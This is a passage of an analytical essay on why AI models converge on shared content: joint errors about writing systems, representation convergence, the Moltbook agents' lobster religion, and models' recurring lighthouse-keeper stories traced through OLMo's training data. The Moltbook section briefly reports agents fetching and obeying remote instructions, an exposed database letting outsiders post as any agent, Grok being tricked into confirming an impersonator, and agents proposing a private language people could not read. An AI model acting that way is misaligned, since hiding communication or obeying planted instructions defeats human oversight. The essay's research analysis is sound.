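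In 172 cases, all four models contradicted the database. In 137 of these, they attributed to a script a feature that it lacks according to the database, and 75 of the 137 were about religion. For each of the ten questions, Fukui also calculated how far each model's error rates departed from those of a model that guesses without looking at the script. These departures correlated at 0.85 to 0.98 for every pair of models. He infers that the bias comes from the web text that all four learned from. He argues that outsiders wrote most of the descriptions of lesser-known scripts and tended to call the scripts sacred, ancient and pictorial.

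The agreement is certainly more than luck. If the models' errors were unrelated, all four would be wrong together on about 5.5 questions (3,000 × 0.255 × 0.206 × 0.185 × 0.188). But some questions are harder than others, which alone produces joint errors. Suppose every model answers the same 60% of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. Each then errs on 20%, close to the actual rates, and all four are wrong together on about 75 questions without any shared bias. The remaining excess suggests a shared bias, though this is only one way to model difficulty.

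The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Fukui calculates the departures by subtracting an expected error rate from each model's actual rate. The expected rate comes from the database alone, so for each question it is the same for all four models. Subtracting the same varying number from unrelated series makes them correlate, just as independent climate models show correlated errors when compared with one observed record. If the expected rates vary across questions as much as each model's own rates do, unrelated models would show a correlation of about 0.5. Fukui reports that the raw error rates agree less closely than the departures and attributes this to differences in how common the features are, but the shared subtraction would have the same effect. Each correlation also rests on only ten questions.

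Some of the errors are mistakes in the database. It lists Arabic and Japanese hiragana as scripts without diacritics, and Egyptian demotic as a script that does not run from right to left. Arabic marks short vowels with diacritics, hiragana uses them for voiced consonants, and Egyptian scribes wrote demotic from right to left. All four models answered these cases correctly, and Fukui counted them as wrong. He accepts that the religion question is disputable, since Buddhists copied many sutras in Mongolian and Manchu script. When he leaves that question out, 97 joint errors remain, with 62 attributing a feature and 35 denying one, and the correlations stay high. Leaving it out does not fix the diacritics errors. He recommends that specialists recode the database without seeing the existing answers, which would be the best next step.

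Even if the shared errors are real, their source is a guess. Fukui chose models from four companies partly because they seemed less likely to share training data, then attributed their agreement to shared training data without measuring any overlap. The models may instead agree because one learned from another's answers. Ai2 has released the training text for its own models, which allows a more direct test. A researcher could put Fukui's questions to OLMo 3, search its corpus for pages on each script, and check whether the model's wrong answers match claims on those pages. If they do, the web explanation becomes much stronger. For now, the study gives decent evidence that the four families share a source of error, but little evidence of what it is.

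### Shared text or a shared world

Models might also agree because they have learned about the same world. Two people who have read entirely different books will both say that a dog is more like a cat than like a bridge. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and similar inputs get similar lists. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that the representations of separately trained networks converge on one statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even when they have different architectures or when one learns from images and another from text.

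For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues found the *k* items nearest to each item in a set, did this in two models, and counted how many of these neighbours appeared in both. Stronger models had more neighbours in common. Another measure, which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, showed only a very weak trend. In 2026 Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement between image and text models falls substantially in larger tests, and Gröger and colleagues criticised how researchers had calibrated the measures.

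Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, defend a version of the hypothesis with a different measure. They look at the direction from one item to another. For items *i* and *j* with representations *a* in one model and *b* in the other, the measure is

cos(*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ, *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)

The score is 1 when the step from *i* to *j* points the same way in both models and 0 when the two directions are unrelated. Each model has its own coordinates, so the team first reduces all representations to the same number of dimensions, evens out their spread, and rotates one model's space to fit the other's. They use separate items for the fitting and the test. Across 25 image models and 19 language models, the average score for concepts such as dog and cat was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between image models, and 0.49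 between an image model and a language model.

Shang and colleagues concede in an appendix that, for models of this size, "complete independence of training data is unattainable". Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia. They use "independently trained" to mean that the models differ in architecture, training objectives, procedures and data selection, though the underlying data may overlap. They offer three safeguards against the suspicion that shared data explains all their results.

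The comparison of image models with language models is the best of these safeguards, since photographs and sentences overlap little as data. Some image models learn from captions, which exposes them to text, so the team also compared Llama with DINO, which learns from images without captions. On individual images and their captions, the agreement was 0.306, almost the same as the 0.311 for a caption-trained model. The second safeguard is that agreement persists between models with very different training sets. Two image models, one trained on the curated ImageNet collection and the other on images and captions from the web, still scored 0.38. The language pair, Llama 3 and Bloomz, scored 0.61 but does not provide the same safeguard, because Bloomz descends from the BigScience project's open model, and Baack records that BigScience also added filtered Common Crawl text to its data. The third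 safeguard is that untrained networks score near zero. This shows that the agreement comes from training, but it does not show whether the cause is common data or a common world. Shang and colleagues say that separating those two remains an open question.

The 0.49 is the figure least likely to come from shared text, so it is fair evidence that part of what models have in common reflects the world. The difference between 0.49 and 0.91 can't be attributed entirely to shared text, because some things are easier to learn from words than from pictures.

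It is unclear how far this explanation applies to myths and festivals. Evidence about the world can show that a model is wrong to represent dogs as similar to bridges, but not that it is wrong to prefer lanterns to bonfires. Still, people do celebrate harvests, and a model trained on any large body of human writing will learn that. For an experimenter who wants to know whether interaction between agents produced a festival, it doesn't matter whether the models learned the custom from the same pages or from separate evidence of the same human habits. Either way, each model had learned it before interacting with another agent.

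### Convergence from a common situation

Agents may also arrive at the same story because they face the same difficulty. Bats and birds both evolved wings, though their common ancestor had none, because flight makes similar demands on any animal. Similarly, agents that forget everything between turns might make up myths about memory in one group after another, with sacred archives and a dread of being erased. Jones and Hauert's argument that agents with little context must keep external records gives this explanation some support. If the explanation is right, a new model family with unrelated training data should also produce such myths, provided its agents are equally forgetful.

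Inheritance and constraint are hard to separate here. Stories about machines that lose their memories are common in science fiction, so a prompt that tells a model it will forget everything may simply lead it to reproduce one. An experimenter can test the two explanations by giving the same agents a full and permanent memory. Myths about memory should then become rare if forgetting produced them, but they should remain if the models produce such stories whenever several AIs talk in a closed world. Suppose that the probability of a memory myth in a group with permanent memory is 0.1 if constraint is the explanation and 0.7 if inheritance is. Finding a myth in that group would then favour inheritance by 7 to 1, and finding none would favour constraint by 0.9 to 0.3, or 3 to 1.

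A result in favour of constraint would not show whether the agents needed one another. A single forgetful agent with a decaying notebook has the same reason to write about memory as twenty agents with a decaying shared store. The solo baseline therefore has to include both the prompt and the decaying notebook, or the experimenter will attribute the effect of forgetting to the group.

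## Moltbook's lobster religion and its sources in fiction

In late January 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a public website, took up a religion whose first tenet was that memory is sacred. Most of these agents lose what they have read when a session ends, so the religion may have been a response to forgetting. It may also have come from science fiction, the software the agents shared, their owners, or other agents' posts.

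### How the religion began

Moltbook is a forum laid out like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. Matt Schlicht built it with the help of his own agent, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Agents write posts, comment, vote, and open topical sections called submolts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports one post on 27 January, 44 on the 28th, about 400 on the 29th and about 7,400 on the 30th, when the site became widely known.

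Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant by Peter Steinberger that connects a language model to its owner's messages, files and tools. The blog post *the lobsters are organizing* recounts that Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, in homage to Anthropic's Claude and its mascot Clawd. The assistant had a lobster theme from early on and was renamed Moltbot, then OpenClaw.

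Willison (2026) explains in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* how an agent joins the site. Its owner sends it a link to a skill, which is a file of instructions that adds an ability to OpenClaw. Following these instructions, the agent registers and adds an entry to its list of periodic tasks. Once at least four hours have passed since its last visit, it has to fetch new instructions from Moltbook and follow them. OpenClaw wakes the agent regularly to do its periodic tasks and calls this the heartbeat.

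On 29 January at 20:40 UTC, an agent posted "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) identifies this as the founding post of Crustafarianism. The blogger Scott Alexander explored the site in its first days, and his Astral Codex Ten post *Moltbook* names the founder as an agent called Memeothy. The agent's owner, who goes by rk, says it founded the religion "while I slept". The first 64 members became Prophets and could add verses to a scripture, the Great Book. Many verses concern the Claw, a kind of divine lobster. The crypto news site ForkLog quotes one in which the speaker wakes without memory and declares, "I am only who I have written myself to be."

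The religion's website listed five tenets: memory is sacred, the shell is mutable, serve without subservience, heartbeat is prayer, and context is consciousness. The list varied between sources. RealClearReligion's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism* (2026) includes "the congregation is the cache", meaning that one should learn in public. ClawHub's *Crustafarianism*, a page in a catalogue of skills, keeps the tenets on memory and service but replaces the others with advice to question one's purpose, build meaningful artifacts and expect the Molt.

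Crustafarianism spread partly as software. Implexa's *Church of Molt* reproduces the skill for joining, in which the agent runs a script that registers it and submits a verse to the Great Book. The agent or its owner can set the text of the verse beforehand, so people may have written some of the verses. ClawHub's claim of more than 850 followers may mean little more than that this many agents ran the script. Alexander estimated that Crustafarianism had tens or hundreds of members after three days. That was far more than the site's other new religions attracted, apart from a rival called Emergence.

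### Which models the agents ran on

There seems to be no published count of the models behind Moltbook's agents. The best source is Alexander's first post on the subject, Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, which says that most of the agents are the same AI, assistants based on Claude. That is an observer's impression from the first days, but it fits the origin of the software.

Some agents did run on other models. Alexander describes an agent called Pith, which called its new model sharper, faster and more literal after its owner moved it to Moonshot's Kimi. The Common Reader's *Moltbook* quotes an agent, possibly the same one, on "waking up in a different body" with its memories intact. An agent's name does not reliably show which model it runs on. An account presenting itself as xAI's Grok passed the site's ownership check, but somebody later admitted to having tricked the real Grok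 into confirming it.

At least two families were therefore present, and one was probably dominant, but we don't know which family wrote which post. The studies of the platform sort accounts by timing, topic and connections, and don't record which model each account used.

### Science fiction in the training data

In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Willison repeats what he told the New York Times, that when one bot asks whether it is conscious and others answer, the bots are acting out "science fiction scenarios" from their training data. Much of what the agents posted does resemble familiar plots, including the religion, manifestos against humanity and a proposal for a private language that people could not read.

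Willison offered this as an observation and did not measure it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models instead draw on human writing about mortality, dependence and lost memory in their training text, and apply it when their instructions describe them in similar terms. An agent could then write anxiously about its next memory loss without having learned from any story about robots.

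The most specific literary precedent is Charles Stross's story "Lobsters" (2001), which became the first chapter of his novel *Accelerando* (2005). In the story, uploaded lobsters form a collective intelligence and want to escape into space. *predictions of moltbook crustafarians and soul md*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the comparison, most of which Claude drew up at the request of a poster who had not read the novel. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search for the closest match among thousands of science fiction stories will nearly always find something. The models do seem to know the book, since Alexander found an agent that claimed to be rereading it.

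The lobsters on Moltbook have a simpler source, however. An assistant with a lobster theme, on a site named after moulting, was likely to choose a lobster god whether or not its model had learned from Stross. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the lobsters are almost no evidence of the story's influence. ForkLog traces even the word "Crustafarianism" to a joke among Clawdbot users. To find out whether Stross contributed anything, a researcher could give the same assistant a heron mascot and ask it to found a religion. If lobsters still turned up more often than other animals, fiction would be a better explanation.

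The religious tendency itself looks more like inheritance. According to Alexander, Adele Lopez had already documented a group of AI faiths, often called Spiralism, whose flowery texts describe a light of consciousness that awakens the AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced such texts in conversation with people, and Anthropic had reported that two copies of Claude left to talk to each other drift towards cosmic bliss. Emergence, another Moltbook religion, was a faith of this kind without lobsters. Alexander reads the Claw as the Spiralist light in lobster form, which would make Crustafarianism a local version of an inherited theme.

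### The shared harness

The tenets follow the workings of OpenClaw closely, and it takes little effort to match them.

| Tenet | Corresponding feature of the software |
|---|---|
| Memory is sacred | Files that preserve notes when a session ends |
| The shell is mutable | A lobster theme, and an agent whose model and settings the owner can replace |
| Serve without subservience | The role of assistant to one owner |
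| Heartbeat is prayer | The regular waking called the heartbeat |
| Context is consciousness | The context window, which holds all the text a model reads before it writes |

One developer has turned the tenets back into software. The program, listed on OpenClaw Directory, implements sacred memory as a log that cannot be deleted, the mutable shell as recovery from a saved copy after a crash, and service without subservience as a request for human approval before risky actions.

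Dube and colleagues estimated the length of each part of a representative OpenClaw agent's context window. The system prompt had about 9,600 tokens, the tool descriptions 8,000, the configuration files 3,430, the state of the agent's Moltbook account 3,750, and the instructions fetched at each heartbeat 500. These add up to about 25,300 tokens before the agent sees any post. A 200-token post is less than 0.8% of that total.

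One of the configuration files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character and contains the sentence "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory." The verse that ForkLog quotes, about waking without memory and being only what one has written, is close to a paraphrase of it. The harness both caused the forgetting and gave the agents a description of it, which they needed only to change from the second person to the first. An experimenter who gave the agents permanent memory to test whether forgetting causes such myths would also have to delete the sentence from SOUL.md.

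Dube and colleagues collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents from the site's first 23 days. A program grouped the English posts into topics, and a language model classified the 733 substantive topics by what they referred to. Topics about the agents' own identity, abilities or experiences made up 10.4% of these topics but contained 21.3% of the posts. Such posts were common in science and technology (24.7%) and rare in economics and finance (5.2%). Repeating the classification with a differently worded prompt gave the same result in 89.8% of cases.

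Holtz found language about identity in a much higher share, 68.1% of the distinct messages from the first three and a half days. He searched for phrases, so a message about a coding job that mentions "my human" could count, whereas Dube and colleagues assign each post to a single topic. Both results show that the agents wrote about themselves a great deal. Moltbook's own instructions encouraged this by suggesting that agents start a discussion about "AI/agent life" and share something they had helped "your human" with. However, only 2.46% of posts in Li's data matched these suggestions, so directly following them cannot account for most of the self-description.

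Dube and colleagues conclude that the harness largely determines what agents talk about. The match between the files and the posts is good evidence, but the figure of 0.8% makes the case look stronger than it is. Thousands of tokens on how to use a calendar have little bearing on the topic of a comment, while the short post that the agent is answering may decide it. The team also inspected only one agent and did not change its files to test their effect. They propose shortening SOUL.md or rotating its contents and measuring whether agents write less about themselves, which would be a much better test than the match between texts.

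### How much people contributed

If an owner ordered an agent to found a religion, that religion would be neither inherited from training nor a product of interaction between agents. Owners could easily have done this on Moltbook. The security company Wiz found that anyone could access the site's database and that about 17,000 human accounts operated its claimed 1.5 million agents. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that an outsider could post as any agent.

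Li tried to separate agents that acted on their own from agents that people directed, using the timing of their posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, and irregular prompts from a person should disturb that pattern. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Li classified accounts with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this rule, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

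The 15.3% is probably too low, because the rule can miss autonomous agents that don't post every time they wake. OpenClaw agents decide at each waking whether to post. If an agent wakes regularly and posts with probability *p* each time, its intervals follow a geometric distribution with mean 1/*p* and standard deviation √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). To score below 0.5, the agent must post on more than three quarters of its wakings. An unprompted agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and falls in the ambiguous group.

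A regular rhythm does not rule out human direction, because an owner can write "keep building your religion" into a file once and the agent will follow that instruction at every heartbeat.

Li relied mainly on a shutdown of the site to validate the method. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, and every agent needed new credentials when the site came back. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after its return, 87.7% had irregular posting rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that agents run by attentive people came back first.

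Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours but dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours. A restart on 2 February would fit the 44 hours. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) also reports 19,753 active agents on that day, which would fit the earlier restart. If Li's analysis used the later date, its "first six hours" began a day after the first agents returned.

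The shutdown could also have created the irregularity. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, with ten posts in all and a 44-hour break in the middle. Its eight normal intervals and one long one give a coefficient of about 1.5, so it would count as human-influenced if the break was included. Many agents that returned early would also have posted before the shutdown, and so have such a break. Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before people did. That contradicts the claim that human-run agents returned first.

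For Crustafarianism and five other famous themes, Li found the earliest post, classified its author, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown. Crustafarianism, the talk of consciousness and the promotion of cryptocurrency each began with an account that had an irregular rhythm. None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but Li could classify only four of the originators by their rhythm. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous and themes begin with accounts at random, the chance that none of the four would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

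The before-and-after comparison is not much stronger. Crustafarian content fell from 0.51% to 0.18% of the total, which Li takes as a sign that people had been sustaining it. Yet the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the site's instructions, fell by a factor of 3.93, compared with 2.88 for Crustafarian content. Jokes also lose their novelty within a week without anyone being disconnected. Li's argument that the founding post reads like human wit is also weak, because current models easily write absurd mock scripture.

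Other evidence for human involvement is more direct, though thin. Alexander searched for owners who had disclosed their prompts and found four cases, most of them some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". He suspected that Crustafarianism lasted because of human guidance or a standing instruction, and said he doubted rk's account. But when he asked his own Claude to take part, it wrote comments much like everyone else's, so people did not have to write the posts themselves, even if they chose the subject. I give this evidence more weight than the rhythms, and leave open whether rk's agent had the idea alone.

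### What passed between agents

The agents wrote a lot but rarely held conversations. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply, and Dube and colleagues classed 94.7% as direct replies. These figures come from overlapping collections of data from the same site, so their agreement confirms the counts but is not evidence about other agent societies.

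Measures of reciprocity agree less well. Holtz reports that 19.7% of links between agents ran both ways, while Li reports only 1.09%. Li compares this with 20 to 30% in human networks, and Holtz's figure is just below that range. The difference may come from the periods studied or from the definitions used, since Holtz counted replies to comments as well as to posts.

Shallow threads do not show that agents had no influence on one another. An agent can read about the Claw, write nothing below the post, and start a thread of its own about the Claw the next day. Li and colleagues tested for influence of this kind with 290,251 posts. They computed a representation of each post's meaning. For every comment an agent made, they took the 20 posts it wrote before and the 20 it wrote after, and calculated how similar each set was to the post it had commented on. The influence of the interaction is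 the difference

Δ = mean cos(posts after, target) − mean cos(posts before, target)

A positive value means that the agent moved towards what it had read. The values centred on zero and were similar to those for randomly chosen posts from the same day. The team also checked whether agents moved towards the style and subjects of their own best-rated posts, and found no more movement than when they shuffled the ratings. In a third test, they published 45 posts asking which users or posts were influential. Only 15 drew any comments, and one drew valid recommendations. The team calls this pattern "interaction without influence".

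This is the best evidence against the idea that exchange shaped the agents' culture, but the test would miss a small borrowing. Suppose an agent's posts usually have a similarity of 0.1 to a sermon about the Claw, and after reading the sermon it writes one post with a similarity of 0.6 and nineteen ordinary ones. Its average rises by only 0.025. A new word or belief could therefore spread widely without changing these averages much. The test also requires at least 40 posts from an agent within the first twelve days, which limits it to the most prolific accounts, many of which were repeating advertisements.

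Alexander found one case that does look like borrowing. AI-Noon, an agent whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, had begun to comment like a Muslim jurist. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, then applied the distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (doing good for show) to agents, and said it had learned more about the idea in a private conversation with AI-Noon. Alexander knew of no other agent doing anything similar, and guessed that a messaging app kept AI-Noon's words permanently in Eudaemon_0's prompt.

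Any large model has learned about *ikhlas* from its training, but applying the concept to insincere agents seems to have required the meeting between AI-Noon, whose owner had given it an unusual job, and Eudaemon_0, whose concerns gave the idea a new use. Dube and colleagues quote an agent that compares checking a skill to the Islamic practice of authenticating a saying through its chain of transmission, and they attribute the analogy to pretraining. But AI-Noon was among the most prolific agents on the site, so the quoted agent may have picked up the idea there instead.

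This case supports a reply to Willison. Stories, jokes and doctrines in human cultures are also largely made of older material, and nobody concludes that conversation contributed nothing to them. Dube and colleagues make a version of this argument, noting that a single agent remembers little of what it reads, but posts persist and agents keep reading and rewriting them, so the platform can change through "response, reuse, and transformation" even while no agent learns. In his first post, Alexander found the agents surprising and some of their reflections deep, although he granted that Reddit is a major source of training data and that models ought to be good at imitating it. Agents constantly founded things but seldom continued them, and after the first weekend his verdict was "not too real yet".

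The reply is right in principle, but Crustafarianism is a poor example of it. The founding post, made when the site held fewer than about 450 posts, already included the Claw, the name of the believers and the limited number of seats. One agent and its owner had combined the lobster joke, the prophets and the awakening before any congregation existed. If exchange between agents contributed, it did so later, in the verses and perhaps in the changing tenets. The Prophet also proposed to the Emergentists that their faiths were facets of one philosophy, and that combination did require two parties. To show that agents changed the tenets, a researcher would have to find the posts where a variant first appeared and the discussion that led to its adoption. Without that evidence, rk or anyone who repackaged the skill may have just edited a file.

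### What several families on one platform add

The mixture of models on Moltbook adds very little to the evidence that interaction produced the religion. A cross-family replication keeps the groups apart, but on Moltbook agents from different families could read each other's posts. If an agent running on Kimi praised the Claw after reading fifty posts about it, the religion had spread to that agent rather than arising independently.

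In the lantern festival example, a replication in a separate family favoured inheritance over a quirk by 0.8 to 0.05, or 16 to 1. If the second family's agents read the first family's posts, they might copy the quirk with probability 0.5, and the ratio would fall to 1.6 to 1. Replication on the mixed platform is therefore a poor way even to rule out a peculiarity of Claude.

Agents from different model families can also share a harness, so separating the families would not make their behavior independent. If one isolated copy of Moltbook had only Claude agents and another had only Kimi agents, both groups would still have the same heartbeat, the same lobster and the same sentence about waking up fresh. If both groups made memory sacred, SOUL.md would be enough to explain it. To test whether the harness was responsible, a researcher would also need a third copy with a different harness, and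 a solo agent with the usual files, a heartbeat and an empty forum.

Agents that change models allow an easier comparison. When an owner moves an agent from Claude to Kimi and keeps its files, its later posts show what persists without Claude. If it still writes about memory and identity in the same way, the files or Kimi's own training are enough to produce that content. Pith's account of such a switch is only one agent's description of itself, but owners make these switches for ordinary reasons, so researchers could ask them for the dates and compare the posts before and after.

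A mixed platform is better suited to studying transmission. A model trained before January 2026 is unlikely to have learned the word "Crustafarianism", except through any trace the Clawdbot joke left online, so an agent that used it probably got it from Moltbook, its owner or a skill file. With a record of each agent's model and what it had read, a researcher could compare how readily Kimi and Claude agents adopted the word. This advantage is temporary, because news sites, blogs and academic papers have now described the religion at length. A model trained on web text from 2026 may propose a lobster church to an experimenter without having interacted with another agent.

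## Elias the lighthouse keeper, a character that four developers' models share

When two agents on Moltbook shared a theme, one could always have picked it up from the other through the site. Models that never interact can also share themes, and a well-documented example is a lighthouse keeper called Elias.

### Twenty thousand stories

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and Ai2's OLMo 7B Thinking to write stories. They sent each model five simple requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each, which produced 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words. Each model wrote alone, so the collection is a solo baseline. They chose small models so they could collect more stories, and observed that larger models of the same families write similarly.

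They had another model, GPT-5.4-nano, list the first names, settings and professions in each story. They kept the words that at least two of the four models used, then applied a statistical method that finds the smallest group of words that clearly stand out from the rest. The eleven words left were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. In one of Gemini's stories, Elias has kept the light for forty years and tends a ball of captured nebula instead of a lamp. Of Claude's stories, 56% are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

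IBM's *Why every AI writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper* (2026) claims that 88% of AI stories feature a lighthouse keeper named Elias Thorne, but the 88.3% figure also includes stories about bakers. According to *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026), 66.6% of the stories contain at least one of the words "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper".

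The repetition is still extreme by human standards. Hamilton and Mimno also counted the eleven words in 272,600 stories that people posted to a Reddit forum for writing prompts. Their counts add up to 3,890, so at most 1.4% of those stories contain any of the words, although they are about as long as the models' stories.

The paper's abstract reports little difference between the models. That is fair for the lighthouse and its keeper, but the models differ in how often they use the names per million words.

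| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

Elias is mainly Gemini's character, Mara is GPT's and Elara is OLMo's. Claude writes about lighthouses more than the others do, but its keepers have other names. Hamilton and Mimno's word selection also makes the models look more alike, because it would have excluded a name that only Claude used.

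### Tracing the words through OLMo's training data

Ai2 publishes the data it trains on, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of OLMo's stories. They began with 2,700 published English novels from 2007 to 2021. "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in those novels and 2,428 times per million in the generated stories, about 900 times as often.

Next they searched the 3.89 billion documents of OLMo 3's pretraining data. To separate fiction from other text, they trained a classifier on 200,000 model-labelled passages. In a test, about a quarter of the passages it marked as fiction were not fiction, which is accurate enough for differences of this size. "Elias" occurs 4.0 times per million words in pretraining fiction, so the web text that OLMo shares with many other models does not account for the character.

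Finally, they searched the post-training data, where the same classifier found 78,958 stories. The names are much more common there, but still far rarer than in OLMo's output.

| Word | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training stories | OLMo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
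| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |

Hamilton and Mimno compare the post-training data with the pooled rate for all four models, but most of the Eliases in that pool came from Gemini. The last column is a fairer comparison because it covers OLMo alone. OLMo uses "Elias" 17 times as often as its post-training stories do, "Elara" 61 times as often and "lighthouse" 194 times as often.

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories contain any of the eleven words. The share rises through the stages of post-training:

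| Stage | Stories | Share with a core word |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference data | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Even 3,053 probably overstates the number of relevant stories, since mayors and bakers are ordinary characters. If the words were as common in the post-training stories as in the Reddit stories, about a third of the 3,053 would be counted without having any connection to lighthouses or Elias.

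### How so few stories could prevail

Nobody has shown by experiment that these stories caused OLMo's habit. The direct test would be to remove them, repeat the post-training and ask the model for stories again. But there are plausible ways for a rare kind of example to dominate a model's output.

One of them concerns the prompts that the stories answered. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, presumably because users asked for those characters. The prompt "Write a story" doesn't ask for any of them, so the model may draw on the few stories in its data that answered equally vague requests. If so, 3.9% is the wrong figure to start from, because the share among answers to vague requests could be much higher. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Hamilton and Mimno found similar behaviour with more complex prompts, though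 they did not study those in detail.

Post-training may also amplify small preferences. Training on preference data raises the odds of answers that score well, and the effects of successive rounds multiply. In a hypothetical case where 4% of a model's stories feature a lighthouse and each of three rounds multiplies the odds by six, the share rises to 20%, then 60%, then 90%. No single stage has to have a dramatic effect.

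Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured such narrowing in thirteen versions of OLMo 3. They had each version answer every prompt sixteen times and compared the meanings of the answers. On creative writing, the untuned base model's sixteen stories were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, and the finished models' stories were as varied as about 2.6. A judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions trained without example answers or preference data kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of the comparisons.

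In the line of models trained to reason before answering, which includes OLMo 7B Thinking, training on example answers removed 62% of the base model's variety across fifteen kinds of task, and training on preference data removed only another four points. The core words are also rarest in the example answers. The rising percentages in Hamilton and Mimno's data therefore don't establish that the keeper came mainly from the preference data or reinforcement learning. In a second line, whose example answers came from a wider range of sources, the example answers removed 38% and the preference data another 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues did not count how often lighthouses appeared, but Ai2 has released the model from each stage, so anyone could ask each one for a story and check when the keeper first appears.

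Explanations for why training would favour this story in particular are conjecture. Hamilton and Mimno found adult content, crude humour and copyrighted characters among the post-training stories, and they suggest that alignment steers models towards whatever is safest. A story about a lonely lighthouse keeper is inoffensive and uses no copyrighted characters. Another proposed cause is that people who rate answers prefer what is familiar, but that does not easily explain a name like Elara, which is almost absent from published novels.

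The preference data could help settle this. Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the winning answer of each pair. If the losing answers mention lighthouses just as often, this stage did not train the model to favor them. If the losing answers rarely mention them, the preference explanation becomes much stronger.

### The family tree

According to the abstract, all current models likely used the relevant preference data. This is an inference. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish their post-training data, so the trace covers only one of the four models.

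Hamilton gave a fuller account by email to Cole (2026), in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, a 404 Media article. He compared model development to "a big family tree", in which developers train on text from one another's models. He put GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT, at its root because its answers fill WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations. "Elias" occurs in 166 of those conversations, in the familiar lighthouse style. Hamilton said that models trained on WildChat picked up the style and that developers then used those models to write new training data, a process he called "like a virus".

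OLMo's data partly supports this account. Collections derived from WildChat supplied about 59,000 of its post-training stories, and only about 3% of those contain a core word. The rate is 20.4% in a collection that teaches models to follow several instructions at once. If later models repeated and concentrated the style, core words would be rarer in the original source than in later collections, as they are here. The same pattern could arise if the later collections contained requests for blander stories. The account also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 wrote about Elias.

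Some evidence comes from beyond the four families. Daniel May, a software engineer who noticed the character before the Cornell study, asked eight models for a ten-sentence story. According to IBM, four wrote about a lighthouse keeper, and two of those named him Elias. Although the sample is very small, it suggests that the pattern is widespread but not universal.

If the closed models did learn the story from the same few sources, the amount of data that two developers share is a poor measure of their independence. The 3,053 stories are fewer than one in a million of the documents that Ai2 trained OLMo 3 on. If two developers' data overlapped only in those stories, any measure of shared text would show almost no overlap, but both their models might write about lighthouses half the time. The earlier calculation about lantern festivals showed that two models can also learn the same custom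 from different pages.

The closed models may not have shared any of this text. Their developers may instead have used human or model judges that rewarded the same harmless kind of story.

### Names that belong to one family

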